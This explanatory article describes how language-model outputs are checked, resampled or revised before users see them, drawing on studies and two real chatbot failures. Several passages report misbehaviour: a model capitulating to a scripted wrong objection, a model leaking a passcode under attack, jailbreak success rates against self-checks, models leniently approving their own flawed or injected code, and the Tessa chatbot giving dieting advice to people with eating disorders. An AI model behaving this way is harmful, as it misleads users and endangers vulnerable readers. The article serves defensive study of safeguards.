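# Checking and resampling language model outputs before users see them

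## What an output check does and where it sits

An output check is a test that runs on a language model's answer after the model has written it and before a user reads it. A language model is a program that takes text, such as a question or an instruction, and produces the words likely to follow. Most of what current models write is usable, but they occasionally produce an aberrant generation, an output that breaks the standard its operator has set. Such an output may be false, harmful or garbled, leak a secret, or fail to follow the model's instructions. An output check is meant to catch it while the operator can still do something about it.

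The generator is the model that writes the draft, and the checker is whatever decides whether the user sees it. Some systems have the generator judge its own draft, some compare several sampled answers to the same prompt, and some have a second model judge the draft. A checker can also be a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) instead of its text.

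### Why the same prompt can give a good draft and a bad one

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. The next step starts from the text with that token added, so a single unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

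A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score z(i), its probability at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Take the simplest case, two candidate tokens whose scores lie 2 apart. At temperature 1 the likelier one comes up 88% of the time, at 0.5 it comes up 98% of the time, and at 2 only 73%. At temperature 0 the software skips the lottery and always takes the token with the highest score.

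On most commercial services, the same request at temperature 0 does not always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. In the laboratory's demonstration, recounted in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical until around token 103, so a short answer would have been the same each time. Temperature 0 is therefore a poor setting for getting a new draft that differs from the old one. Developers cannot always choose the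 temperature. According to OpenRouter's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting.

Two tests by Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, show how much resampling can matter. They gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem that it nearly always solved, then sent a scripted objection insisting on a wrong answer. The model's next reply contained an incorrect answer in 62 of 100 runs and kept the right one in the other 38. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the role of a customer service agent with a secret passcode, and one attack prompt got it to reveal the passcode in 11 of 50 runs. Watts and Sokol had searched for prompts that cause failures, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. But each test used the same prompts in every run, so a system that could recognise the bad replies could have replaced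 them with good ones by resampling.

### One request, from prompt to reader

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) describe a complete pipeline for small models that a company runs on its own machines. An input check first rejects known attack patterns and harmful requests. If a request passes, a classifier identifies what the user wants and selects matching handling instructions. A retrieval step then searches the company's documents and adds any sufficiently relevant passages to the prompt. The generator writes a draft only after these steps.

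The draft goes to the release stage, which is the output check proper. It has four parts:

- A response filter screens the text again for harmful or forbidden material.
- A semantic check looks for harmful meaning that the filter's explicit rules do not cover.
- A consistency check generates several variants of the answer at different temperatures and measures how far they agree, on the theory that an invented answer will wobble.
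- A faithfulness check, which runs only if the retrieval step found something, asks the model whether the passages support the draft.

Based on these, the stage either releases the draft or blocks it and shows the user a safe substitute.

Blocking is the simplest response to a failed check, but it leaves the user without an answer. Some systems try to provide one instead. In revision, a model rewrites the rejected draft, keeping whatever was good in it. In resampling, the system discards the draft and generates a new one from the same prompt. A system can also use a fallback model, which answers when the request or the first model's draft is flagged.

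Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a fallback arrangement in which classifiers can stop a request before the model has written anything, or stop the answer partway through. The system can then pass the request to another Claude model, and the reply names the model that wrote it. In biology, Anthropic reroutes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. The purpose differs from that of resampling, because Anthropic wants a less capable model to write the answer so that even a bad draft would give a malicious user less help. Anthropic says users can turn the switch off, in which case the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or choose a less capable model themselves.

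A check can keep a bad draft from the reader entirely only if the system holds back the whole draft until the check has finished. Many services instead stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them, so if a classifier flags an answer halfway through, the first half is already on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to discard such fragments when an answer ends in a refusal, but on a streamed request with a fallback model, that model continues from the text already written. Without streaming, the fallback model starts afresh and the fragment never appears.

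### Why it is the last defence

An output check runs after every other safeguard. By the time a draft exists, developers have trained the model to refuse certain requests, the operator has written instructions for it, and an input filter has screened the prompt. Each of these safeguards misses some harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues point out that compressing a model to fit on small machines can weaken its safety training, and that anyone with access to an open model's parameters can undo that training. Their test model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, blocked only 69% of 200 harmful prompts when its training was the only safeguard. Any harmful draft that the output check also misses goes straight to the reader, as does every draft in a system without an output check.

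The output check comes last, so how much it adds depends on the layers before it. Zhou and colleagues ran 400 harmful requests through their pipeline and removed parts of it in turn. With everything in place, one request succeeded. Removing only the output check left the figure at one, because the input check had already stopped nearly everything. With only the input check removed, 27 requests succeeded, compared with 66 when both were removed, so the output check stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded without the input check.

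That experiment used harmful requests, which input filters are built to catch. But many faulty outputs begin with an innocent question. If a customer asks about an airline's refund rules and the model gets them wrong, the prompt contains nothing to filter, and the output check is the only safeguard that examines the text containing the error.

### Misses and false alarms

A checker can err by passing a bad draft, which is a miss, or by rejecting a good one, which is a false alarm.

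| | Checker passes the draft | Checker rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Good draft** | Correct release | False alarm |
| **Bad draft** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The research literature uses "false positive" for both mistakes. Papers on resampling treat acceptance as the positive result, so a false positive is a bad draft that got through. Papers on safety classifiers treat a flag as the positive result, so a false positive is a harmless text that the classifier stopped. Anthropic's guide uses the second meaning. Zhou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a miss a "false release".

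A stricter checker misses less harmful content but raises more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues tested their input and output checks together on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. The system let 24 harmful prompts through and blocked 21 benign ones, while the model without these checks let 62 harmful prompts through and refused three benign ones.

Results also depend heavily on what the checker is looking for. On a set of 600 test scenarios, the SafeShield pipeline correctly handled 97% of those about invented facts but only 70% of those about harmful output. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to cases that call for a value judgement, such as comparisons between protected groups. The 97% is also not a general rate for catching falsehoods. On 400 answers to harder questions that rest on false premises, the consistency check alone would rank a randomly chosen invented answer as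 less stable than a randomly chosen correct one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two failures that reached users

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline and directing people to a chatbot named Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the replies moved from healthy eating habits to weight loss, recommending that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The charity took Tessa offline within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

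Accounts differ on how the advice got there. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a question-and-answer feature that generates new text. Cass's founder said the contract covered this change, but the charity's chief executive said nobody had told them about it. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) treats the chatbot as purely scripted, which is hard to reconcile with the founder's account.

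The same advice appears in many diet guides, and a general filter for harmful content would probably have passed it. It was dangerous because of who was reading it, so the check needed the charity's own policy against calorie targets and weight-loss goals. Checking against that policy is not difficult. For example, a fixed rule that looks for a number followed by the word "calories" would have caught part of the advice.

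Reddy and Reddy tried several safeguards on 50 invented prompts that sought dieting advice. Strict instructions to the generator stopped 11, a keyword filter on the input stopped 26, and a model that judged the finished draft against the policy stopped all 50. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they published no false alarm figures and their prompts asked for forbidden content, which Maxwell's opening question did not.

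In the other case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

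The chatbot's reply is polite, specific and plausible, so a checker that saw only the reply would have had no grounds to stop it. The checker would also have needed the bereavement policy and an instruction to compare the two. SafeShield's faithfulness check makes this kind of comparison, and Zhou and colleagues found that without the documents, the checker mostly raised false alarms. Over 200 examples, the share of drafts blocked rose from 5.5% to 34%, and the share of correct release decisions fell from 96% to 69.5%.

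It is uncertain whether Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves the point unclear. If the chatbot drew on a prewritten text, it would have given every customer the same wrong reply, and an output check could not have obtained a better one by asking again.

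### Random lapses and systematic faults

A random lapse is a bad draft from a prompt that usually yields good ones, and a new draft may well avoid it. A systematic fault recurs in every draft because the model has learned something false or the prompt misleads it. GPT-3.5-turbo's leaked passcode was a random lapse, since 39 of 50 drafts did not reveal it. Faults can also fall between these extremes, as in the mathematics test, where 62 of 100 replies were bad.

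Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has pure bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. Researchers have observed that resampling often fixes failures caused by variance. They also found that variance's share of the error grows the longer a model reasons or acts before it answers.

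In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. On short factual questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that on easy questions the errors of larger models become more consistent. On the hardest questions, they found that the share of variance stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The errors that remain in better models are evidently not all random, though the proportions may have shifted, since newer models have overtaken the ones both groups tested.

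Refusals show the same mixture. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each at varying temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts drew different decisions on different runs, sometimes a refusal and sometimes partial or full compliance. The rest drew the same decision every time, in most cases a refusal. In the model Larsen studied most closely, decisions varied most where the rules are vague. They differed between runs for 89% of requests for copyrighted text and for none of the requests about self-harm.

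A single draft does not show whether a fault is occasional or systematic. The leaked passcode would look the same whether it appeared in one draft out of five or in all of them, and only sampling more drafts can distinguish the two cases. If the fault is systematic, every draft will be bad, and the system will keep resampling until it reaches a limit or the checker mistakenly passes a bad draft.

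## Asking the model to judge its own draft

The model that wrote the draft is the easiest checker to install because it is already running. An operator can send the draft back to it with a question, without needing a second model, training data or access to the model's internals. When self-correction was becoming popular, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a model able to recognise a fault should not have written it in the first place. The methods make sense only if this objection can be answered.

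### Why recognising a fault can be easier than avoiding it

One unlucky token choice can send a whole answer in the wrong direction, because the generator normally cannot go back and change it. A checker reads the finished text and answers a different question about it, so it won't necessarily repeat the error.

Some standards are also much easier to check than to meet. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver must find values for a set of true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition on a list. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list.

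There is direct evidence that models can recognise harmful content in their own output. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) had three small models complete a sentence about their own output and compared the probabilities of the words "harmless" and "harmful". The two models trained to follow instructions sharply separated harmful from harmless text. Even a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, without extensive safety training, did reasonably well.

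None of this helps when the model has learned something wrong. A model that has learned the wrong refund period will put it in the draft and then approve the draft.

### A yes-or-no question

The simplest self-check is to prompt the model a second time. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives an example. The software pastes the finished draft into a new prompt and asks the model, yes or no, whether the draft is illegal, unethical or harmful to any person. If the model answers yes, the user sees a fixed apology instead of the draft.

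This short prompt contains only the draft, so the model judges a diet tip without knowing who asked for it. A longer version adds the user's message and a list of conditions, such as that the draft should answer the question and contain no personal information, but it uses more tokens and takes more time. Operators can also write their own questions and run several in a row, such as one about inappropriate content and another about leaked data. The first "yes" stops the draft.

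Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, may reach their token limit before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The toolkit then receives an empty reply and blocks the draft, even if the draft is good. NVIDIA advises operators to raise the limit for these models. It describes its prompts as only a starting point and recommends a purpose-built safety model where the generator does not follow them reliably.

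In *SafeBehavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of check misses. They used five types of jailbreak (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) and had the model decide whether its own answer was harmful. Without any defence, 34% to 84% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded, depending on the type. With the self-check, three types failed completely and the other two succeeded 8% and 16% of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct was worse at judging its own answers, and three of the five types still succeeded in 20% to 28% of attempts. False alarms were rare, at 2% or less.

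Each of those attacks was tried only once. In a further test, an attacking model read the replies and wrote a stronger prompt for each new round, and 96% of these attacks got past the self-check within three rounds.

### A verdict at the end of the answer

Using a second prompt to judge a draft requires the model to read the draft again. Reddy and Reddy avoid this by having the model write its answer and its verdict in a single response. After the answer, the model adds a short machine-readable field recording whether the answer is safe and which rules it breaks. The software holds the answer back until it has read the field, then displays the answer only if the verdict is "safe". If the field is missing or garbled, the software discards the answer. The verdict comes last so that the model can base it on the whole answer.

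This design and the separate judge both blocked all 50 prompts seeking dieting advice. This design used 1.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected model, while the judge used 2.1 times as many, and both took 1.2 times as long. But the model could also leave the answer empty when it recognised a forbidden request, and those cases counted as blocked, so the result does not show how often the model wrote a bad answer and then rejected it.

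There is reason to think that models are too lenient in exactly this position. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on tasks such as writing code patches and using software tools. The models rated the correctness or risk of the work in one of three places:

- in the same answer that contained the work;
- in reply to a follow-up question in the same conversation;
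- in a fresh conversation, where the work appeared in the user's message.

When models rated their own patches in a fresh conversation, they scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when they gave the rating in reply to a follow-up question, and to 89% when they gave it in the same answer as the patch. Mostly, the models scored broken patches higher, while their scores for working ones changed less. In one setting, this leniency made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

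Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference. The effect depended on whether the work appeared in the model's part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the work itself. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples written by someone else will therefore probably overestimate how well it works. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the same model review the work in a fresh session. This is meant to remove the cue, but it gives up the saving that made the appended verdict attractive.

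### Critique followed by revision

Developers can use a verdict to reject a draft, but not to improve it. To get a better draft from the same model, they commonly prompt it three times, first for an answer, then for a list of the answer's problems, and finally for a new answer that takes those problems into account.

SafeBehavior, a system by Zhao and colleagues, revises only the drafts it can't clearly classify as safe or harmful. The model first summarises what the user wants and refuses if the aim is clearly harmful. Otherwise it writes a draft, lists any harmful elements and possible policy breaches, and gives the draft a risk score between 0 and 1. The system shows the user drafts that score below 0.3 and refuses the request if the score is above 0.7. For scores in between, the model rewrites the draft using the user's question and the policy.

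No more than 8% of attempts using the same five types of jailbreak succeeded against the full system, which raised no false alarms on benign requests. Most of this protection seems to come from scoring drafts rather than revising them. Zhao and colleagues found that an average of 3% of attacks succeeded against scoring alone and 10% against revision alone, compared with 2% against both together. Revision is mainly meant to keep the useful parts of a borderline draft, a benefit that attack success rates don't measure.

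### Checks while the model is writing

The methods above check a complete draft, while Progressive Self-Reflection, the method in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, interrupts the model every 32 tokens to check the text so far. Each time, the software inserts that text into a sentence that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful" and compares the model's probabilities for "harmless" and "harmful" as the next token. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the model continues writing. Otherwise, the software deletes everything written since the last check that passed and either generates a new continuation from there or gives a safe reply.

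This is a form of resampling that discards a few words instead of the whole answer. It could also suit services that stream their text. As long as the checks continue to the end, the software would only have to hold back the newest 32 tokens, because it never goes back further than the last point that passed a check.

The best-known results come from HExPHI, one of eight sets of harmful prompts. With checks up to the end of the answer, the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single check lowered Llama's share to 11.1%. Scores on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and summarising conversations, hardly changed.

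The method was much less effective against other attacks. When prompts disguised a request as a language game, Llama's rate of harmful replies fell only from 88.6% to 46.2%, and Qwen's from 95.8% to 84.8%. An attack that hides the request in computer code still succeeded against Llama 60.5% of the time. Phan and colleagues explain that the method can catch only what the underlying model can identify as harmful, so a disguise that gets past the generator tends to get past the check as well.

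Phan and colleagues also compared the method with separate safety models, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator. NemoGuard, the best of these safety models, let through less harmful content than self-checking on three of six prompt sets, more on two, and the same amount on one. A mid-sized model checking itself appears able to come close to a specialised 8-billion-parameter checker without the memory needed to run one. The frequent stops slow down generation, so they trained a small predictor that reduces the number of stops on prompts that look harmless.

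### Errors planted in the model's own turn

All of these methods assume that a model will correct an error in its own text if it knows better. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this assumption while holding the model's knowledge constant. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Tsui put the same error either at the start of the model's own answer and let the model continue, or in the user's message and let the model reply. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it left the error in its own answer.

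The test has three parts:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as one plus one making three;
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution;
- 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from solutions that a language model had written.

A correction counts if the model ends up with the right final answer. From the two success rates Tsui calculates a "blind spot":

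blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn).

A model that corrects errors equally well in both positions scores 0, and one that corrects only the user's errors scores 1. The score is also set to 0 if the model corrects none of the user's errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, corrected 65.2% of the errors in the school problems when they were in the user's turn but only 1.9% when they were in its own turn, so its blind spot on that set is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

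Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This shows that models often fail to correct errors they have the knowledge to correct. The figure is not the share of their own mistakes that models overlook in practice, because it is a ratio and the models did not make the tested errors themselves. Tsui attributes its size to the experimental design. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

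When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. On the school problems, the share of errors that models corrected in their own turn rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The models could make these corrections without further training. But every item in the test contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers "Wait" would spoil if a service added it to every draft.

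Training data is a likely explanation. People who write model answers for training usually submit clean ones, so the data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and then noticing it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in the datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In several ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none of these words. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

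To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, which suggests that it learned a habit rather than new knowledge. This result is for one small model. On the school problems, training raised the share of its own errors that the model corrected from 1.9% to 36.3%, but lowered the share of the user's errors that it corrected from 65.2% to 55.6%. Because the blind spot is a ratio of these two rates, both changes shrank it, though most of the improvement came from the model correcting more of its own errors.

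In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a stricter criterion, which counted an objection only if the model named the false claim and rejected it. They tested nine models in twelve combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems per combination. In ten of the twelve, the model objected clearly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when the researchers copied a false claim from its own reasoning into a user's message, a tool's output or a memory note. GPT-4o, for instance, objected to 40% of the false claims in its own reasoning and 90% of those in a user's message.

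However, the final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. This limits the benefit for a reader who sees only the final answer, but the change of position could matter a great deal for a checker, whose job is to point out errors.

### Errors that models make themselves

A model often would not have made the planted error itself, so Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and not corrected. The blind-spot formula is useless for these errors because the models had by definition corrected none of them in their own turn, so any success in the user's turn would give a blind spot of 100%. The correction rate in the user's turn is still informative, and it was between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the type of question.

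This is far less than results with planted errors would suggest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 57.6% of the genuine mistakes in another model's solutions, but only 6.4% of its own mathematical mistakes. The two sets of problems differed, and the second included some at olympiad level, but excluding those raised the figure only to 12.5%. For small models at least, a change of position seems unable to correct most of the errors that remain in the draft.

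Tsui calls the 4.3 to 10.8% a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The range may also understate what a yes-or-no check could catch, because a correction counted only if the model found the right answer, whereas a checker only has to notice that something is wrong.

A model that is better at detecting its errors isn't always better at correcting them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, and corrected even fewer when given its own guess about where the error was. A Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Both models are old, but the result is relevant to choosing between revision and resampling. A model that detects its errors well but corrects them poorly is better used as a checker, with a new draft replacing the one it rejects.

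### When revision makes a good draft worse

If the model wrongly condemns a good draft, blocking it loses a good answer, but revising it may show the user a bad one instead. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that this happened often enough to cancel the benefit of revision. When they took GPT-4 through the three prompts on school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of criticism and revision, and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, a single round reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

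Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A live service can't do this because it doesn't have the correct answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers were used this way, but fell to 75.1% when they weren't.

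Another apparent gain came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the instructions for revision spelled out requirements that the original request had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the initial drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. An operator who knows the standard should state it in the first prompt before testing whether a self-check helps.

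### What newer and reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models learn to question their work as they go, and this shows in how they handle planted errors. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning that they sometimes did slightly better with errors in their own turn than with errors placed elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B objected to 76.7% of the false claims in its own reasoning, and that moving the claims elsewhere made no statistically clear difference.

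These models reverse their judgments much less often when the answers are their own. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined how eight models continued reasoning after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of their further reflections confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares immediate answers with answers given after full reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often ends in the same wrong answer. Khullar and colleagues varied how much the models could reason before rating their own work, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce their bias toward leniency.

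The two sets of findings are compatible. A model catches a planted error on review because the error conflicts with what the model would have produced itself. When an error comes from the model's own reasoning, it is consistent with everything else the model has written, and the model misses it by repeating the same reasoning during the review.

Explicit revision has nevertheless improved since 2023. Stav and colleagues tested it on five more recent models, again without outside help, and found gains on every set of tasks when they pooled the models. How much a model gained depended on whether it could check its answer. For three of the models, the table shows the share of all questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

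| Task | Model | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert-level exam questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 8.5% |
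| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the puzzles, where a model can check the conditions one by one, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong. On the exam questions, it brought little net improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got only 11% of them right, and revision made more than three quarters of those answers wrong while correcting a slightly larger number of others. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models on that exam, gained just over one percentage point.

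Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within the reasoning tasks, where revision helped more on the types of question that were easier to verify. They did not test long-form writing or summaries, which make up much of what chatbots produce and rarely come with a list of conditions to check. Without a clear standard, revision can make answers worse. In one of their word games, the model had to give a one-word clue that pointed a partner to certain words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could revise its clue, it replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score went down.

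## Comparing several samples of the same answer

A model that reviews its own draft often repeats the reasoning that led to its errors. To avoid this, an operator can resend the original prompt several times, without the draft, and compare the answers. The theory is that a fact the model has learned well will recur in nearly every answer, while an invented detail will change between answers. If five answers give five different birth years for an obscure painter, at least four are wrong. If all five give the same year, the model has probably learned it, though what it learned may be wrong.

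### Choosing an answer or flagging one

In majority voting, the software shows the user the most common answer. Wang and colleagues proposed this for reasoning problems in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model works through a problem several times and only the final results count as votes, so different lines of reasoning can add votes to the same answer. Consistency checking instead uses the amount of disagreement to decide whether an answer is safe to show. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) also uses the name "Self-Consistency", but for a method that flags answers.

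Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen. If a model solves a problem in 60% of independent attempts, a majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If it solves the problem in only 40% of attempts, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Voting often does better than this in practice, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half the votes.

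A vote always produces a winner, even if only two of five answers agree, whereas a consistency check would flag the disagreement. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or option letters. It can suppress other occasional lapses if the software can recognise them. For example, a vote between replies with and without the passcode would usually have removed GPT-3.5-turbo's leak.

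### Testing a draft sentence by sentence

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares one particular draft with other samples. It comes in several versions. One uses an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, run this version as follows:

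1. The generator writes the draft and then five more answers to the same prompt, at temperature 1.
2. The software splits the draft into sentences.
3. For each sentence, the entailment model estimates the probability that each of the five answers contradicts it.
4. The software averages the five probabilities.
5. The highest average of any sentence becomes the risk score of the whole draft.

Suppose a draft gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the probabilities of contradiction are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The sentence scores 0.7, the mean of the five. The draft also scores 0.7, even if every other sentence scores 0.1, because the software uses the highest sentence score, not the mean. The draft fails if its score is above a threshold the operator sets.

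This version has trouble with omissions. If the other answers never mention when the bridge opened, they don't contradict the date, so an invented year can get a low score. Another version looks for the most similar sentence in each of the other answers. It penalises a sentence that has no counterpart, but it can rate two sentences as very similar when they differ only in a date.

### Counting meanings with semantic entropy

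Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It measures how widely the answers to a prompt differ in meaning, so "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as the same answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) describes the usual procedure for grouping answers by meaning. The first sampled answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to a group if an entailment model classifies the two answers as implying each other. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

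Two answers belong in the same group only if each implies the other. "Ottawa, in Ontario" implies "Ottawa", but the shorter answer does not imply the longer one. A strict entailment model would put them in separate groups, although both correctly name the capital of Canada.

The software then calculates

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all groups. For ten samples, this gives:

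| Size of the groups | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| Ten groups of 1 | −(10 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

A system might pass a draft when H is below 0.8 and reject it otherwise. Ten identical answers give an H of 0, so the draft would pass even if all ten were wrong.

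Thresholds set for one implementation do not apply to another. Li, Dai and Li use logarithms to base 2, which makes every value 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. OpenHalDet weights each answer by the probability the generator gave it, while simpler versions count the answers.

Semantic entropy also measures how much the answers to a prompt vary, so it can't show whether a particular draft is one of the odd ones. If ten answers fall into groups of 8, 1 and 1, H is 0.64 whether the user is about to see one of the eight matching answers or one of the other two. Li, Dai and Li generate the draft separately, at a temperature of 0.05, and calculate the entropy from nine further answers at 0.8. If the entropy is high, they treat the draft as suspect without comparing it with the nine. SelfCheckGPT compares the draft with the samples, so it can detect a draft that disagrees with them.

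A small sample can also miss a model's uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35% of cases. Raising the temperature produces more disagreement, but Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that too much variety artificially inflates the entropy, while too little can conceal real inconsistency. The operator therefore has to tune the temperature and the threshold together.

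### Splitting long answers into claims

If ten biographies of the same person agree on almost everything, but each contains one detail that the others lack, no two of them imply each other. The software then puts each biography in its own group and reports the maximum entropy of 2.30, the same score it would give if the biographies agreed on nothing.

Pesaranghader and Li recommend breaking a long answer into single facts and measuring the entropy of each one separately. For example, a sentence about a chemist born in Leeds in 1950 contains a profession, a place and a year. The software prompts the model several times about each fact, and can then flag the year as doubtful but not the place. This allows one claim to be removed while the rest of the draft is kept.

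A draft with 20 claims needs 200 extra answers at ten samples per claim, although each answer is short. SelfCheckGPT takes less computation for long drafts because it compares every sentence with the same few samples. However, it gives each sentence only one score, even if the sentence contains three facts.

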